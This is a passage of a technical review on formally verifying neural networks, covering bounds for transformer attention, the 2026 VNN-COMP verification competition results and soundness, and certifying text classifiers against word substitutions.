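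Liao and colleagues add two heuristics to speed up the solver in their exact method, but Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, still describe the approach as less scalable than bound propagation. Huang and colleagues say that exact methods do not yet scale to transformers the size of BERT, a widely used language model for classifying text. A proof about a sparsemax model also doesn't carry over to an agent trained with softmax.

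Branch and bound is a compromise between the two approaches. It starts with loose bounds and splits the query only where they fail. GenBaB, which Zhouxing Shi and others published in 2025, extends this method from ReLUs to general nonlinear functions, including products of two variables, so it can work on transformers. Its test cases include small image classifiers of the kind used in the verification competition.

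Products need many splits, though. For q and k in [−1, 1], reducing the McCormick envelope's maximum error from 1 to 0.01 requires splitting the domain into 100 equal boxes, and a single attention score in GPT-2 small contains 64 products. Branch and bound can avoid much of this work by splitting only the operations that matter most to the final answer, but there may be many of them.

The set representation can also do some of the splitting. A *hybrid constrained zonotope* adds linear equations between the weights and requires some weights to be exactly −1 or 1. It can therefore represent several separate pieces, so it can capture ReLU exactly and cover the curve of an exponential function with two narrow zonotopes, which fit more tightly than one wide one. Finding the exact range of such a set takes exponential time in the worst case. In *Scaling Hybrid Constrained Zonotopes with Optimisation*,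 Winninger, Urban and Wei derive a looser bound that can be computed in polynomial time. They also reduce the memory for one set of 1,000 variables from about 10 gigabytes to 300 megabytes by storing only the nonzero entries.

Winninger and colleagues certify no transformer with this method, and say that it needs further work before it can be used on large language models because its looser bounds may not be tight enough. Their rule for multiplying two sets also seems to need correcting, and bounds that rely on it would not be sound. Suppose the equations confine one factor to [−1, 0.1] and the other to [−0.1, 1], and both sets have their centre at 0. The published formula puts the product in [−0.1, 0.1], although −1 times 1 is −1.

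### Choosing better planes for the products

The two most recent methods return to linear bounds and improve how they treat products. Shi and colleagues always use the same one of the two lower planes in the McCormick envelope. For q and k in [−1, 1], the two planes are

−q − k − 1 and q + k − 1.

Both planes have the same average gap to the product, so neither is better in general, but the choice can matter a lot for a particular query. If the network's worst case occurs near q = k = 1, where the product is 1, the first plane gives −3 and the second gives exactly 1.

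Huang and colleagues observe that any weighted average of the two planes is also a valid lower bound with the same average gap. If the second plane gets a share α between 0 and 1, the blend here is

(2α − 1)(q + k) − 1.

The same applies to the two upper planes. The verifier can then adjust each share by gradient ascent to raise the final bound on the score difference, much as α-CROWN adjusts the slope of a ReLU's lower bound.

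A second method uses a curved lower bound, which is (q + k)²/2 − 1 in this example. Its average gap is 2/3, compared with 1 for the planes. But bound propagation needs planes, so the verifier has to use a tangent to the curve. This loses the advantage, because every such tangent lies on or below one of the blended planes throughout the box. In the experiments, the blends certified a larger average radius than the tangents in all 18 combinations of dataset, depth and distance measure.

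Huang and colleagues used the same architecture as Shi and colleagues and tested 60 word positions from Yelp and 50 from SST. The blends increased the average certified radius by 0.3% to 10%. For three-layer models and Euclidean distance, the radius rose from 0.130 to 0.142 on Yelp and from 0.271 to 0.279 on SST. Checking one radius on a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, compared with 21 seconds for the older method.

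In the paper's table of results, one of the two new methods had the largest radius in about 86% of the comparisons, though many of those wins were by a few per cent. This supports the statement in the results section that the approach did better than the older method in more than 85% of cases. The introduction makes a much stronger claim, that the approach verifies 85% of the instances that existing methods cannot.

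Liu and colleagues arrive at the same blends by a different route. The larger of two planes L₁ and L₂ is always a tighter lower bound than either alone, and it can be written as

max(L₁, L₂) = L₁ + ReLU(L₂ − L₁).

This is not linear, but replacing ReLU(z) with its usual linear lower bound αz gives (1 − α)L₁ + αL₂. With the bound written this way, transformer verifiers can use techniques for ReLU networks, including optimising α.

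Their models are also larger, with eight heads, a width of 512 and up to six layers. Liu and colleagues also test TinyBERT, a compact relative of BERT with four layers and a width of 312. They ran 140 tasks on each of ten models, varying one word in each task and measuring the perturbation as the sum of the absolute changes to the embedding's coordinates. The optimised blends made little difference with one layer, but with six layers the certified radius was up to 3.6 times the radius from the bounds of Shi and colleagues, and on TinyBERT it was up to 2.7 times.

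Those are the best cases, and a smaller experiment suggests that the benefit is often slight. Liu and colleagues fixed the radius for a three-layer SST model and compared the proven lower bounds on the difference between the two labels' scores. The optimised blends improved the bound by 0.46% on average. The log-sum-exp softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues improved it by 1.18%, and the two together by 1.61%. So in this model, tightening the softmax bounds helped more than tightening the product bounds, even though the product is the harder problem according to Ataei's theorems.

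On the six-layer models, the optimised blends took an average of 11 to 16 minutes per task on two NVIDIA A6000 graphics cards, compared with 8 to 11 seconds for the fixed planes. Liu and colleagues also offer a fast rule that chooses one plane for each product by comparing how far L₂ − L₁ can rise above zero and fall below it. They report that this certified up to 1.8 times the older radius. It is unclear why, because if the range comes from the separate bounds on q and k, as in their formula, the two distances are always equal and comparing them gives no basis for choosing a plane.

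Comparing certified radii between papers is risky. When Huang and colleagues ran the method of Shi and colleagues on their own three-layer Yelp model, it certified an average radius of 0.130, compared with 0.072 in the original paper. The two experiments used the same architecture and method but different trained weights and test sentences. The gap between the two averages is far larger than the 9% gained by tuning the planes.

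### What each extra layer costs

On Yelp, Shi and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.483 with one layer, 0.149 with two and 0.072 with three. On SST the averages were 0.454, 0.315 and 0.173. Interval arithmetic certified far smaller radii, which fell on Yelp from 0.0003 with one layer to less than a billionth with three.

Most of the decline in certified radius probably comes from the bounds, because the models did not become noticeably more fragile as layers were added. On Yelp, the nearest word that changed the answer was about 1.0 away with one layer and 1.1 away with three. On SST, this distance fell only from 0.66 to 0.59. The true radius is unknown, since some point between two words could change the answer at a shorter distance.

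One reason is that the first attention layer spreads the perturbation of one word to the other positions, so from the second layer on, the verifier has to handle queries, keys and values that vary at every position. Each layer also receives ranges that the previous layer's bounds have already widened, and the error on a product grows with the square of those widths.

A verifier's overestimates can compound abruptly across layers. Suppose each layer leaves the width w of every range unchanged, but the verifier reports w + w²/2. After six layers, a starting width of 0.1 gives a reported width of only 0.14, while a starting width of 1 gives about 53,000. Real layers are more complicated, but the same feedback explains why a verifier can succeed easily at one radius and fail completely at another only a few times larger.

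Tuned planes slow the growth of the error but don't stop it. In Huang and colleagues' experiments on Yelp, going from one layer to three divided the certified radius by 2.4 with the fixed planes and by 2.3 with the blends. Liu and colleagues report larger gains in deeper models, which have more products to tighten and more accumulated error to remove. Verifiers can process their six-layer models in minutes, so for now imprecise bounds are a greater limitation than computing time. If the certified radius kept halving with each layer, a 12-layer model would have a radius about 500 times smaller than a three-layer one. Nobody has measured this, and the rate varied between the two datasets.

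### Why the certified models classify text

Transformers that classify text are usually *encoders*, in which every token can attend to every other. Those that write text are *decoders*, in which a token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. Decoders are harder to verify because they output a score for every possible next token, and the chosen token is then added to their input. Their attention is no harder to bound than an encoder's, and a verifier has fewer attention scores to consider.

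For a classifier with two labels, the verifier needs to prove one inequality between two scores. To prove which token a decoder will write next, it has to show that one token's score exceeds every other token's, which takes about 50,000 inequalities for GPT-2. The decoder then runs again with that token added to its input. If the same token scores highest for every input in the set, the verifier can treat it as fixed and continue. If two tokens are possible, it has to check the continuations of both. With two possibilities at each of 20 steps, there are about a million replies to check.

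The property to be verified also changes. Local robustness makes sense for sentiment classification, where a slight change to one word of a review shouldn't change the result. A seller's agent, however, should vary its reply with what the buyer writes, as long as no price in the reply is below the floor. Verifying this requires a way to read prices from text as well as bounds on the network.

Convention and computing limits also affect the size of the models certified. Huang and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both follow the experimental design of Shi and colleagues, including the two review datasets, because it allows a direct comparison with the older bounds. Shi and colleagues left out pretrained models such as BERT because existing techniques could not bound them tightly. Six years later, Huang and colleagues gave much the same reason and also cited a shortage of graphics processors.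 Work on GPT-2 has so far produced only proofs about parts of the model or proofs of narrower claims.

The weight counts in the table below are estimates from the published widths and exclude embeddings. The radii are averages in straight-line distance, except for those of Liu and colleagues, who use the sum of absolute changes.

| Source | Layers, width | Weights | Words varying | Certified radius | Time |
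|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 1, 256 | 0.5 million | 1 | Yelp 0.483, SST 0.454 | – |
| Shi and colleagues | 3, 256 | 1.6 million | 1 | Yelp 0.072, SST 0.173 | up to 21 s per radius, as run by Huang and colleagues |
| Shi and colleagues | 3, 256 | 1.6 million | 2 | Yelp 0.035, SST 0.083 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 1, 256 | 0.5 million | 1 | Yelp 0.323, SST 0.468 | – |
| Huang and colleagues | 3, 256 | 1.6 million | 1 | Yelp 0.142, SST 0.279 | up to 100 s per radius |
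| Liu and colleagues | 6, 512 | 9.4 million | 1 | up to 3.6 times that of the older bounds | 11 to 16 min per task |
| Liu and colleagues (TinyBERT) | 4, 312 | 4.6 million | 1 | up to 2.7 times that of the older bounds | 3 to 5 min per task |

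## What do the verification competitions show?

Certified radii from different papers are hard to compare because the models, test inputs and computers differ. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), held every year since 2020, removes most of those differences. Its organisers now run all the verifiers themselves, on the same networks and properties. Transformers are a small and difficult part of the competition.

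### How the competition works

An *instance* consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A *benchmark* is a set of related instances, such as robustness queries about 100 images on one classifier. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets its time limits, which normally add up to six hours at most. Each team picks one of three types of Amazon server that cost about the same, and in 2026 10 of the 13 tools ran on a machine with a single A10G graphics card. A large company could afford much more computing power, so it might be able to prove properties that timed out in the competition.

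A tool scores 10 points for a proof or a valid counterexample and nothing for a timeout or an "unknown". A wrong answer loses 150 points, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times out of 16. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100, which gives a benchmark of 12 instances the same weight as one of 1,080.

The penalty for wrong answers can outweigh the points for right ones, even when most answers are right. NeuralSAT, which came fourth in 2026, answered 89% of the instances in one benchmark correctly but scored zero on it, because it gained 9,630 points for its right answers and lost 12,900 for its 86 wrong ones.

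The organisers usually don't know the correct answers in advance. When tools' results conflict, the tool that reported a violation must supply an input that shows it, and the organisers run the network on that input. If the property fails, all the tools that reported it as proved were wrong. Nobody checks the proofs, so a tool that wrongly reports a proof normally loses points only if another tool finds a counterexample.

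### The 2026 results

Ladner and colleagues report results for 13 tools from 11 teams. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) had listed seven a year earlier. α,β-CROWN, which combines CROWN's linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics card, won in both years.

The main part of the competition, the regular track, contains the benchmarks that at least half the participants voted to include. In 2026 it had 24 benchmarks and 3,373 instances. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of the instances, or 94%, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182.

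We can infer little about transformers from that percentage. Almost a third of the instances come from safeNLP, whose networks have about 4,000 parameters. ViT, the only benchmark devoted to transformers, supplies 6% of the instances but 77 of the 209 that α,β-CROWN failed to settle. Many of the other instances are easy. The deliberately simple entry that uses CROWN-style bounds without branching settled 1,551 instances, or 46% of the track.

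The results also reflect what experts can do on networks they know. Teams may tune their tools, and they propose many of the benchmarks. The α,β-CROWN team proposed seven of the 24 benchmarks, including ViT, and worked with outside collaborators on one of the seven. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning as one idea for future editions. A firm that ran the same tool on its own network would probably do worse, at least at first.

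Second place went to vibecheck, which settled 3,108 instances. A two-person team at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, mostly running Opus 4.8. It combines established techniques, such as bound propagation, zonotopes and slope optimisation, with a branch-and-bound solver the team calls "maybe new". It received no penalties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN received one.

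This suggests that a small team can now build a competitive verifier quickly. But vibecheck also fell short on the transformers, with 111 proofs to α,β-CROWN's 123, so attention is still hard to bound even with faster programming. Its clean record is encouraging but doesn't establish that the code is sound, because the organisers don't check proofs.

### Two small vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts an image into square patches and treats each patch as a token. The ViT benchmark, which developed from the work on GenBaB, contains two such networks. They sort the 32-by-32-pixel photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes.

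| | Two-layer model | Three-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads | 3 | 3 |
| Patch width | 16 pixels | 8 pixels |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Accuracy on ordinary images | 59.8% | 62.2% |

The networks have between 68,000 and 76,000 parameters. The benchmark's designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow, and trained them on adversarial examples, which tends to lower accuracy. Each attention head computes only 16 scores for an input of four patches and 256 for an input of 16 patches, while a message of 100 tokens would require thousands.

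The designers also followed Shi and colleagues in avoiding standard layer normalisation. They instead used batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both taken from the training data. These numbers are fixed once training ends, so the operation is linear and needs no relaxation. This removes one of the main sources of loose bounds, but the results, like those of Shi and colleagues, don't carry over to GPT-2.

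In each query, all 3,072 colour values of an image may change by up to 1/255, one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. The verifier has 100 seconds to prove that the correct class keeps the highest score. Liu and colleagues' six-layer text models have more than 120 times as many weights as these networks, but those experiments searched for whatever radius the verifier could certify, while the competition fixes the radius, here 1/255, in advance.

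The designers also filtered out images on which an attack with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each found a misclassification, and images that a basic CROWN-like method could prove robust. They then kept 100 images for each model. A score of 61.5% is therefore a share of the difficult images that remained, not the share of all images on which the network is provably robust.

| Tool | Instances credited as proved, out of 200 |
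|---|---|
| ACT | 200 |
| α,β-CROWN | 123 |
| vibecheck | 111 |
| PyRAT | 70 |
| NeuralSAT | 63 |
| n2v | 20 |

At face value, ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, has solved the benchmark. It typically took 0.8 to 1.5 seconds per instance, even on many that no other tool solved. If its proofs are correct, they are a large advance on anything else in the competition.

ACT's results on other benchmarks give reason to doubt its ViT results. On a benchmark of ordinary ReLU networks that classify images, α,β-CROWN proved 25 properties and ACT proved two. On another, which tests an image classifier against distorted digits, ACT was right about all 64 true properties but wrong about seven of the eight false ones. A verifier that declared properties true too readily would produce this pattern, and it would not be penalized on ViT, where no tool has a counterexample.

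ACT's proofs may still be sound. The seven errors may have been faulty counterexamples, and ACT may use a technique that suits transformers, although its team's description of the tool doesn't mention one. But the benchmark's designers warn that filtering out known failures may leave it unable to expose unsound verifiers. Until somebody checks ACT's proofs independently, α,β-CROWN's 123 is the safer figure. By that count, the best verifier still leaves almost 40% of the queries in a 2023 transformer benchmark unresolved.

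### Why parameter count misleads

The competition also includes networks about 2,000 times as large as these transformers, and tools can verify many properties of these larger networks. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on seven benchmarks from the regular track.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that may vary | Instances | Proved | Refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 |
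| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| safeNLP | 4,000 | 30 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 |
| ViT | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 |
| TLL Verify Bench | 17,000 to 67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 |
| cGAN | 500,000 to 68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | one pixel to the whole image | 18 | 18 | 0 |

VGGNet16 is an image classifier with more parameters than GPT-2 small. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its robustness properties, 15 of them in under half a minute each and the other three in 17 to 19 minutes. In some queries only one pixel can vary, which leaves most of the network's ReLUs in a fixed state. In others the whole image can vary, so even the number of varying inputs doesn't determine how hard a query is. Difficulty also depends on the perturbation radius and the type of network.

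Most of VGGNet16's parameters also add little difficulty to verification. About 103 million of them are in a single 25,088 by 4,096 weight matrix. Multiplying by a matrix is a linear operation, so linear bounds pass through it without relaxation. A verifier loses precision at the nonlinear operations, and a parameter count doesn't show how many of those there are or how widely their inputs range.

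LSNC-ReLU has only 275 parameters. The tools must prove that a controller for a small drone keeps reducing a measure of the drone's distance from stable flight. Only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of the 68 true properties. PyRAT proved none, although it proved 15 of the 18 properties of VGGNet16, a network with half a million times as many parameters.

TLL Verify Bench is the closest match in form to the seller's price floor. Each of its networks has a single output, which must stay above or below a given number whenever every input is between −2 and 2. Five tools settled all 32 instances, and α,β-CROWN usually took less than 8 seconds. Current tools can therefore readily bound one number over a whole input domain, even for a network with nominally 67 million parameters, though these networks have only two inputs and many of their weights are zero.

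The cGAN networks are large models with only five input numbers, a distance and four values describing the surroundings. One part of the network uses these to generate a picture of a road with a vehicle at that distance, and a second part estimates the distance from the picture. The tools must prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Some of these networks contain vision transformers, and the pictures have thousands of pixel values, but the five inputs determine both the picture and the estimate. A proof covers only the pictures that the generator makes from a small range of those inputs, not photographs from a real camera.

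Cersyve resembles the price floor in a different way, because its properties must hold over the entire bounded set of states that a controlled system can be in. One property is that a system that starts in a certain safe set never leaves it. To state this as a single query, the benchmark's designers build the controller and the system's physics into the network. α,β-CROWN, vibecheck and NeuralSAT settled all 12 instances. These are global proofs, but the networks have at most 4,000 parameters and six inputs, and the designers have equations for how the system behaves, while a seller has no comparable equations for what a buyer will write next.

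### A language benchmark without the language model

SafeNLP is the documented benchmark closest to a conversational agent. It uses two collections of sentences, one about whether the user is talking to a machine and the other about medical questions. It represents each sentence as 30 numbers using Sentence-BERT, a language model that converts sentences into vectors. A small network with 128 ReLUs then assigns the sentence to one of two classes.

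To create the queries, the authors altered characters and words in each sentence and had another language model rephrase it. They then took the smallest box containing the resulting vectors. The verifier must prove that the classifier gives the same, correct answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 1,080 queries within the limit of 20 seconds per query. They refuted 662 of them, or 61%, though a point in the box where the classifier fails need not correspond to any sentence.

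The proofs start from the 30 numbers, so they don't cover Sentence-BERT, which is far larger than the classifier and does most of the interpretation of the text. If Sentence-BERT places a rephrased question outside the box, the certificate doesn't apply. The paper suggests using verified classifiers as filters in larger systems, but such a filter has the same gap.

One other benchmark may involve conversation. The extended track, for benchmarks with less support in the vote, included 50 queries on a single network called smart_turn_multimodal_2026. This may be a version of Smart Turn, an open-source model that predicts whether a speaker has finished talking, but that is a guess from the name, as the organisers have not yet published a description. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck found counterexamples to all 50 properties, so the benchmark has produced no certificates.

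The new format for writing queries, VNN-LIB 2.0, is a more useful development for language models. Unlike the previous version, it can express a property that involves several networks or several runs of the same network, which matters because a language model runs once for each token it writes. Every benchmark in the regular track was available in the new format. Researchers would still have to encode how the system picks each token and how to read a price from the result, and then find a verifier that could handle the query.

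### Wrong answers from verifiers

The tools received 1,135 penalties in the regular track for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. Agate, an early version of a new tool, accounted for 955 of them. Its developer blames a last-minute bug that spoiled the tool's counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 penalties, nnenum 58, the simple baseline 14, ACT ten, SobolBox two, and CORA and α,β-CROWN one each. The other five tools had none.

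These totals combine false proofs with faulty counterexamples, which have different consequences. All three of ACT's errors on the aircraft networks, for example, were false alarms about properties that other tools proved. A seller who received a false alarm might waste time fixing an agent that was already safe, but one who relied on a false proof could sell below the floor.

Tools can also get credit for answers that aren't proofs. SobolBox searches for a network's highest and lowest outputs by sampling inputs and improving the most promising ones. If all the outputs it finds satisfy the property, it can report that the property holds. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", since the search may have missed the worst input. The competition still credited SobolBox with verifying 204 properties, including all 20 true ones in TLL Verify Bench and 115 of the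 139 in the aircraft benchmark.

Sampling works well on these networks because they have few inputs. With two inputs, 10,000 points make a 100-by-100 grid, so few violations would go undetected. With 30 inputs, even a grid with two points along each dimension needs about a billion points. SobolBox's success suggests that some of the competition's easier properties could be tested convincingly without a proof, but the approach would not extend to a buyer's message.

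NNV and n2v, two tools from Vanderbilt University, also include a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. An instance therefore counts as "verified" in the competition if a tool reported that the property was true and nobody showed otherwise. For sound tools, the number of verified instances equals the number of proofs.

The organisers have two benchmarks for catching unsound verifiers. One encodes logic puzzles whose answers its author already knows. The other, SoundnessBench, contains counterexamples that its designers hid from standard attacks. α,β-CROWN received its only penalty on SoundnessBench, where NeuralSAT received eight. A verifier could pass both benchmarks and still be unsound.

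It would be better if each verifier wrote out its proof in a form that a much simpler program could check. The seller would then have to trust only the checker. Ladner and colleagues describe requiring such proofs as a longer-term goal, and tools can already produce some of them. But in 2026, a tool could still claim to have a proof without supplying it.

### Real numbers and computer numbers

A correct proof about a neural network may not hold for the network as it runs, because computers round numbers. In standard 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 100,000,000 leaves it unchanged, since the format can't store enough digits. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting before adding the 1 gives 1.

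Different graphics cards and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give slightly different outputs for the same input. The margin a seller needs above the floor therefore depends on the hardware and software.

The verifier also rounds its own calculations. Suppose the true lower bound on a price is 99.999999, but rounding turns it into 100.000001. The verifier would then wrongly report that it had proved the price is at least 100. It can prevent this by always rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up, though this makes it slower. PyRAT's developers claim that their tool is sound in this sense when it runs on an ordinary processor. According to Kaulen and colleagues, they entered it in the 2025 competition on a machine without a graphics card. In 2026 they chose a machine with one.

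Rounding also complicates the judging of counterexamples. Earlier editions accepted an input as a counterexample if it came within a small tolerance of breaking the property. Ladner and colleagues point out that this changes the property being checked. If an agent's lowest possible price is 100.00005, one tool could correctly prove that the price never falls below 100, another could submit the input that gives 100.00005 as a counterexample, and the judges would have to accept both answers even though they contradict each other.

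Under the 2026 rule, a counterexample's input must lie exactly within the permitted set. The organisers run that input through the network on a fixed version of the software and check the output. A price of 99.99 would clearly violate the floor, and any tool that had claimed a proof would lose 150 points. A price of 100.00005 would fall within the tolerance of 0.0001, so the tool that found it would get full points, but any tool that had claimed a proof would keep its points.

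For an agent that outputs a price as a number, a margin of a cent would normally cover rounding errors of this size, but an agent that writes text is more sensitive to them. If the tokens for "98" and "101" have almost equal scores, a rounding error in the last digit can change which one the agent writes. A margin on the price doesn't prevent this, so the proof would need a margin on the difference between the two scores at every step where the wrong token could lead to a price below the floor.

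## What changes when the inputs are words?

A pixel can become one level brighter out of 256 and the picture still looks the same. A buyer can replace the word "cheap" with "inexpensive" or "lorry", but can't change a token by a similarly small amount. The network turns each token into a vector, called its embedding, which can be moved by any amount. But almost none of the points in a small region around an embedding are the embeddings of other tokens, so they don't correspond to anything a buyer could type.

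When the inputs are words, it is harder to say which inputs a proof should cover. Researchers describe a set of texts by listing them, enclosing their embeddings in a continuous region, or naming the edits that turn one text into another, such as synonym swaps and typing errors.

### Listing the texts

If a message has 20 words and each word has five acceptable versions, there are 5²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10¹³, possible texts. Checking them all at a million evaluations a second would take about three years. A message with ten such words would take about ten seconds. Free text of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 allows 10²⁵⁰ possible messages, too many for any computer ever to list.

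Some useful sets of inputs are small enough to list. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019), in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, consider the film-review sentence "you 've seen them a million times" with up to three characters replaced by nearby ones on the keyboard, which gives 2,951 variants. The sets are far larger when every word can change. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, let an attacker replace each word of a film review with a similar one, which gave a median of 10³¹ variants per review and a maximum of 10²⁷¹.

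Many of the texts on a list start the same way, so a verifier can reuse some of its work. *NLP Verification* (Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a verifier for recurrent networks that stores the network's state after each shared beginning and reuses it. The same method would work for a decoder, because its tokens attend only to earlier ones. In the 20-word example, it cuts the number of words to process by a factor of 16, which reduces the time from three years to about ten weeks. But each extra word still multiplies the work by five.

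### Enclosing the embeddings

Instead of running the network on every text, a verifier can surround the texts' embeddings with a region and bound the network's output over all of it. The tightest convex region around a set of points is their *convex hull*, which is a line segment for two points and a triangle for three. A *box* is looser but simpler, since it is defined by only the smallest and largest value of each coordinate.

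A verifier can build one region for each position in the message and let the positions vary independently. In the example with 20 words, 100 vectors then describe all 9.5 × 10¹³ texts. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) defines its sets of synonyms this way because the number of combinations grows too quickly to list them all.

If two synonyms have embeddings (0, 0) and (1, 1), their hull is the diagonal between them, while their box is the whole unit square. A network that computes the difference between the two coordinates outputs 0 for both words and everywhere on the hull, but its outputs over the box range from −1 to 1. The box would also contain an unrelated word at (0.9, 0.1).

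Computing a hull's faces can take too many steps to be practical. Casadio and colleagues say the number of steps grows as p^(m/2) for p points in m dimensions, so 100 points in 30 dimensions would need on the order of 10³⁰ steps. A verifier can sometimes avoid this computation, because a linear function over a hull reaches its highest and lowest values at the corners, which are the embeddings themselves. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues therefore run each corner through the network's first layer and take the highest and lowest results, without computing the hull.

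Even an exact hull contains points that are not words, and the property can fail at those points. Suppose a network computes

f(x) = 1 − 4x(1 − x),

and the only two tokens sit at x = 0 and x = 1. The property f(x) ≥ 0.5 is true for both tokens, since f equals 1 at each. But at x = 0.5 the function drops to 0, and the property fails everywhere between about 0.15 and 0.85. A verifier working on the interval [0, 1] would report a violation that no text can produce.

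This false alarm comes from the choice of region, so better bounds can't fix it. The false alarms that Liu and colleagues try to reduce come from loose bounds on the network's output, and a tighter relaxation removes some of them. Here the verifier's answer is correct for the interval, and even a complete verifier would give it. The error is at least a safe one, because a proof over the region still covers every text inside it.

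### The first certificates for word substitutions

In 2019, Jia and colleagues used boxes and interval arithmetic to certify networks that label IMDB film reviews as positive or negative. They allowed each word up to eight substitutes with nearby word vectors, using vectors adjusted to keep words with opposite meanings apart. They also excluded substitutes that made the text much less probable under a language model. The table gives their results for a small convolutional network on 1,000 reviews.

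| Training | Correct despite an attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| With randomly altered reviews added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| To minimise the worst-case interval bound | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The share of reviews that the network classifies correctly under every allowed substitution lies between the values in the two columns. For the network trained on the interval bound, those values are almost equal. Computing certificates for all 1,000 reviews took five seconds, while the attack, which searched for harmful substitutions, took more than three hours.

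This depended on training the network to be verifiable, which lowered its accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%. The training also adjusted the word vectors so that boxes fitted more closely around them. Without that adjustment, no network reached more than 52.2% certified accuracy on the development data. The table's first row corresponds to the situation of a seller whose agent has already been trained in the ordinary way.

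Giving all synonyms the same vector would ensure that swapping them had no effect, but it would also give some words with opposite meanings the same vector. Jia and colleagues found that merging every chain of neighbouring words would put 19,122 words from a vocabulary of 50,000 in a single group, including both "good" and "bad".

Huang, Stanforth and colleagues studied the case in which only a few symbols may change. They treat the whole sentence as a single vector x, because one box per position would include texts in which every symbol has changed at once. They take the convex hull of x and all its single-substitution variants. Stretching this hull from x by a factor of three makes it contain every text with up to three substitutions. This works because, if three substitutions change the vector by d₁, d₂ and d₃, then x + d₁ + d₂ + d₃ is the average of x + 3d₁, x + 3d₂ and x + 3d₃.

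For a sentence of 20 words with four alternatives each, 81 corners cover all 76,081 texts with at most three substitutions. But the corners lie three times as far from x as the single substitutions do, so the verifier must also prove the property for changes to one word that are much larger than any real synonym would cause.

Both teams mainly certified shallow networks, including one from Jia and colleagues with a simple form of attention. Interval bounds widen with depth, and *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that they became too loose to give any usable result on BERT.

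### Regions with few sentences in them

A certificate over a region is of little use if nobody would write a sentence that falls inside it. A certified radius can relieve concern about synonym attacks, as Liu and colleagues suggest, but only for synonyms whose embeddings lie within it. On the three-layer Yelp model of Shi and colleagues, the radius was only about a fifteenth of the distance to the nearest word that changed the answer, so many harmless synonyms could lie outside it.

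Casadio and colleagues measured this problem for whole sentences, using safeNLP's medical questions and its questions about whether the user is talking to a chatbot. They altered these sentences automatically, for example by adding typing errors or deleting words, and counted how many of the altered sentences fell inside at least one region. They also recorded how many of the regions ERAN, a sound but incomplete verifier, could verify for an ordinarily trained classifier.

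| Regions | Chatbot questions: proved | New sentences inside | Medical questions: proved | New sentences inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubes of radius 0.005 | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cubes of radius 0.05 | 0% | 38.47% | 5.00% | 28.49% |
| Boxes around altered versions of each sentence | 1.80% | 47.67% | 50.09% | 28.74% |
| One large box around the whole class | 0% | 50.91% | 0% | 37.13% |

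The share of successful proofs is misleading when reported alone. It was very high for the smallest cubes, but on the medical data those cubes contained only 10 of the 11,209 new sentences. Larger cubes contained far more sentences, but the verifier succeeded on almost none of these cubes.

Boxes fitted around altered versions of a sentence did better on both measures than cubes of radius 0.05. When the classifier was trained to resist attacks inside such boxes and checked with Marabou, a complete verifier developed from Reluplex, the share proved rose to 45% for chatbot questions and 82% for medical ones. For chatbot questions, the boxes filled only about 6 × 10⁻²³% of the space around the training sentences, yet contained nearly half of the new sentences. Sentences evidently cluster, so a small region can be useful if it has the right shape.

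The 47.67% figure probably overstates how well the boxes cover new questions. Casadio and colleagues made the test sentences by altering the same originals they had used to build the boxes, and some of the alterations were of the same kinds. It is unknown how many questions phrased from scratch would fall inside.

A region can also contain sentences that differ in meaning from the original. Casadio and colleagues asked Vicuna, an open-source chatbot, to rephrase a message in which a user said they liked chatting to a human and asked "are you one?". One rephrasing was "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which no longer asks about the agent's identity. If the embedding of that sentence lies in a verified region, the classifier provably gives it the wrong label.

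Two people checked 50 of Vicuna's rephrasings of sentences from the chatbot collection. One judged that 20% no longer deserved their original label, and the other judged that 24% didn't. They often disagreed about which labels still applied. Casadio and colleagues therefore propose reporting an *embedding error*, the percentage of verified regions that contain at least one sentence of another class. A wrong label may be tolerable when it makes a filter block too much, for example if the chatbot discloses that it is a machine without being asked. It is more serious when the verified class is "safe to answer".

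### Counting edits

Researchers can define the set of texts without using embeddings. *AdaptDel* (2025) defines the *edit distance* from one sequence to another as the smallest number of allowed edits (insertions, deletions or substitutions) that turns the first into the second. A classifier is robust at radius r if every text within r edits of the input gets the same label.

Every text in such a set is real, but the sets grow quickly with distance. A message of 50 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 has about 10 million neighbours at distance one and roughly 5 × 10¹³ at distance two. At a million evaluations a second, checking every text in the first set would take ten seconds, and in the second about a year and a half. The definition doesn't provide a faster way to check the property, so larger distances need some kind of bound.

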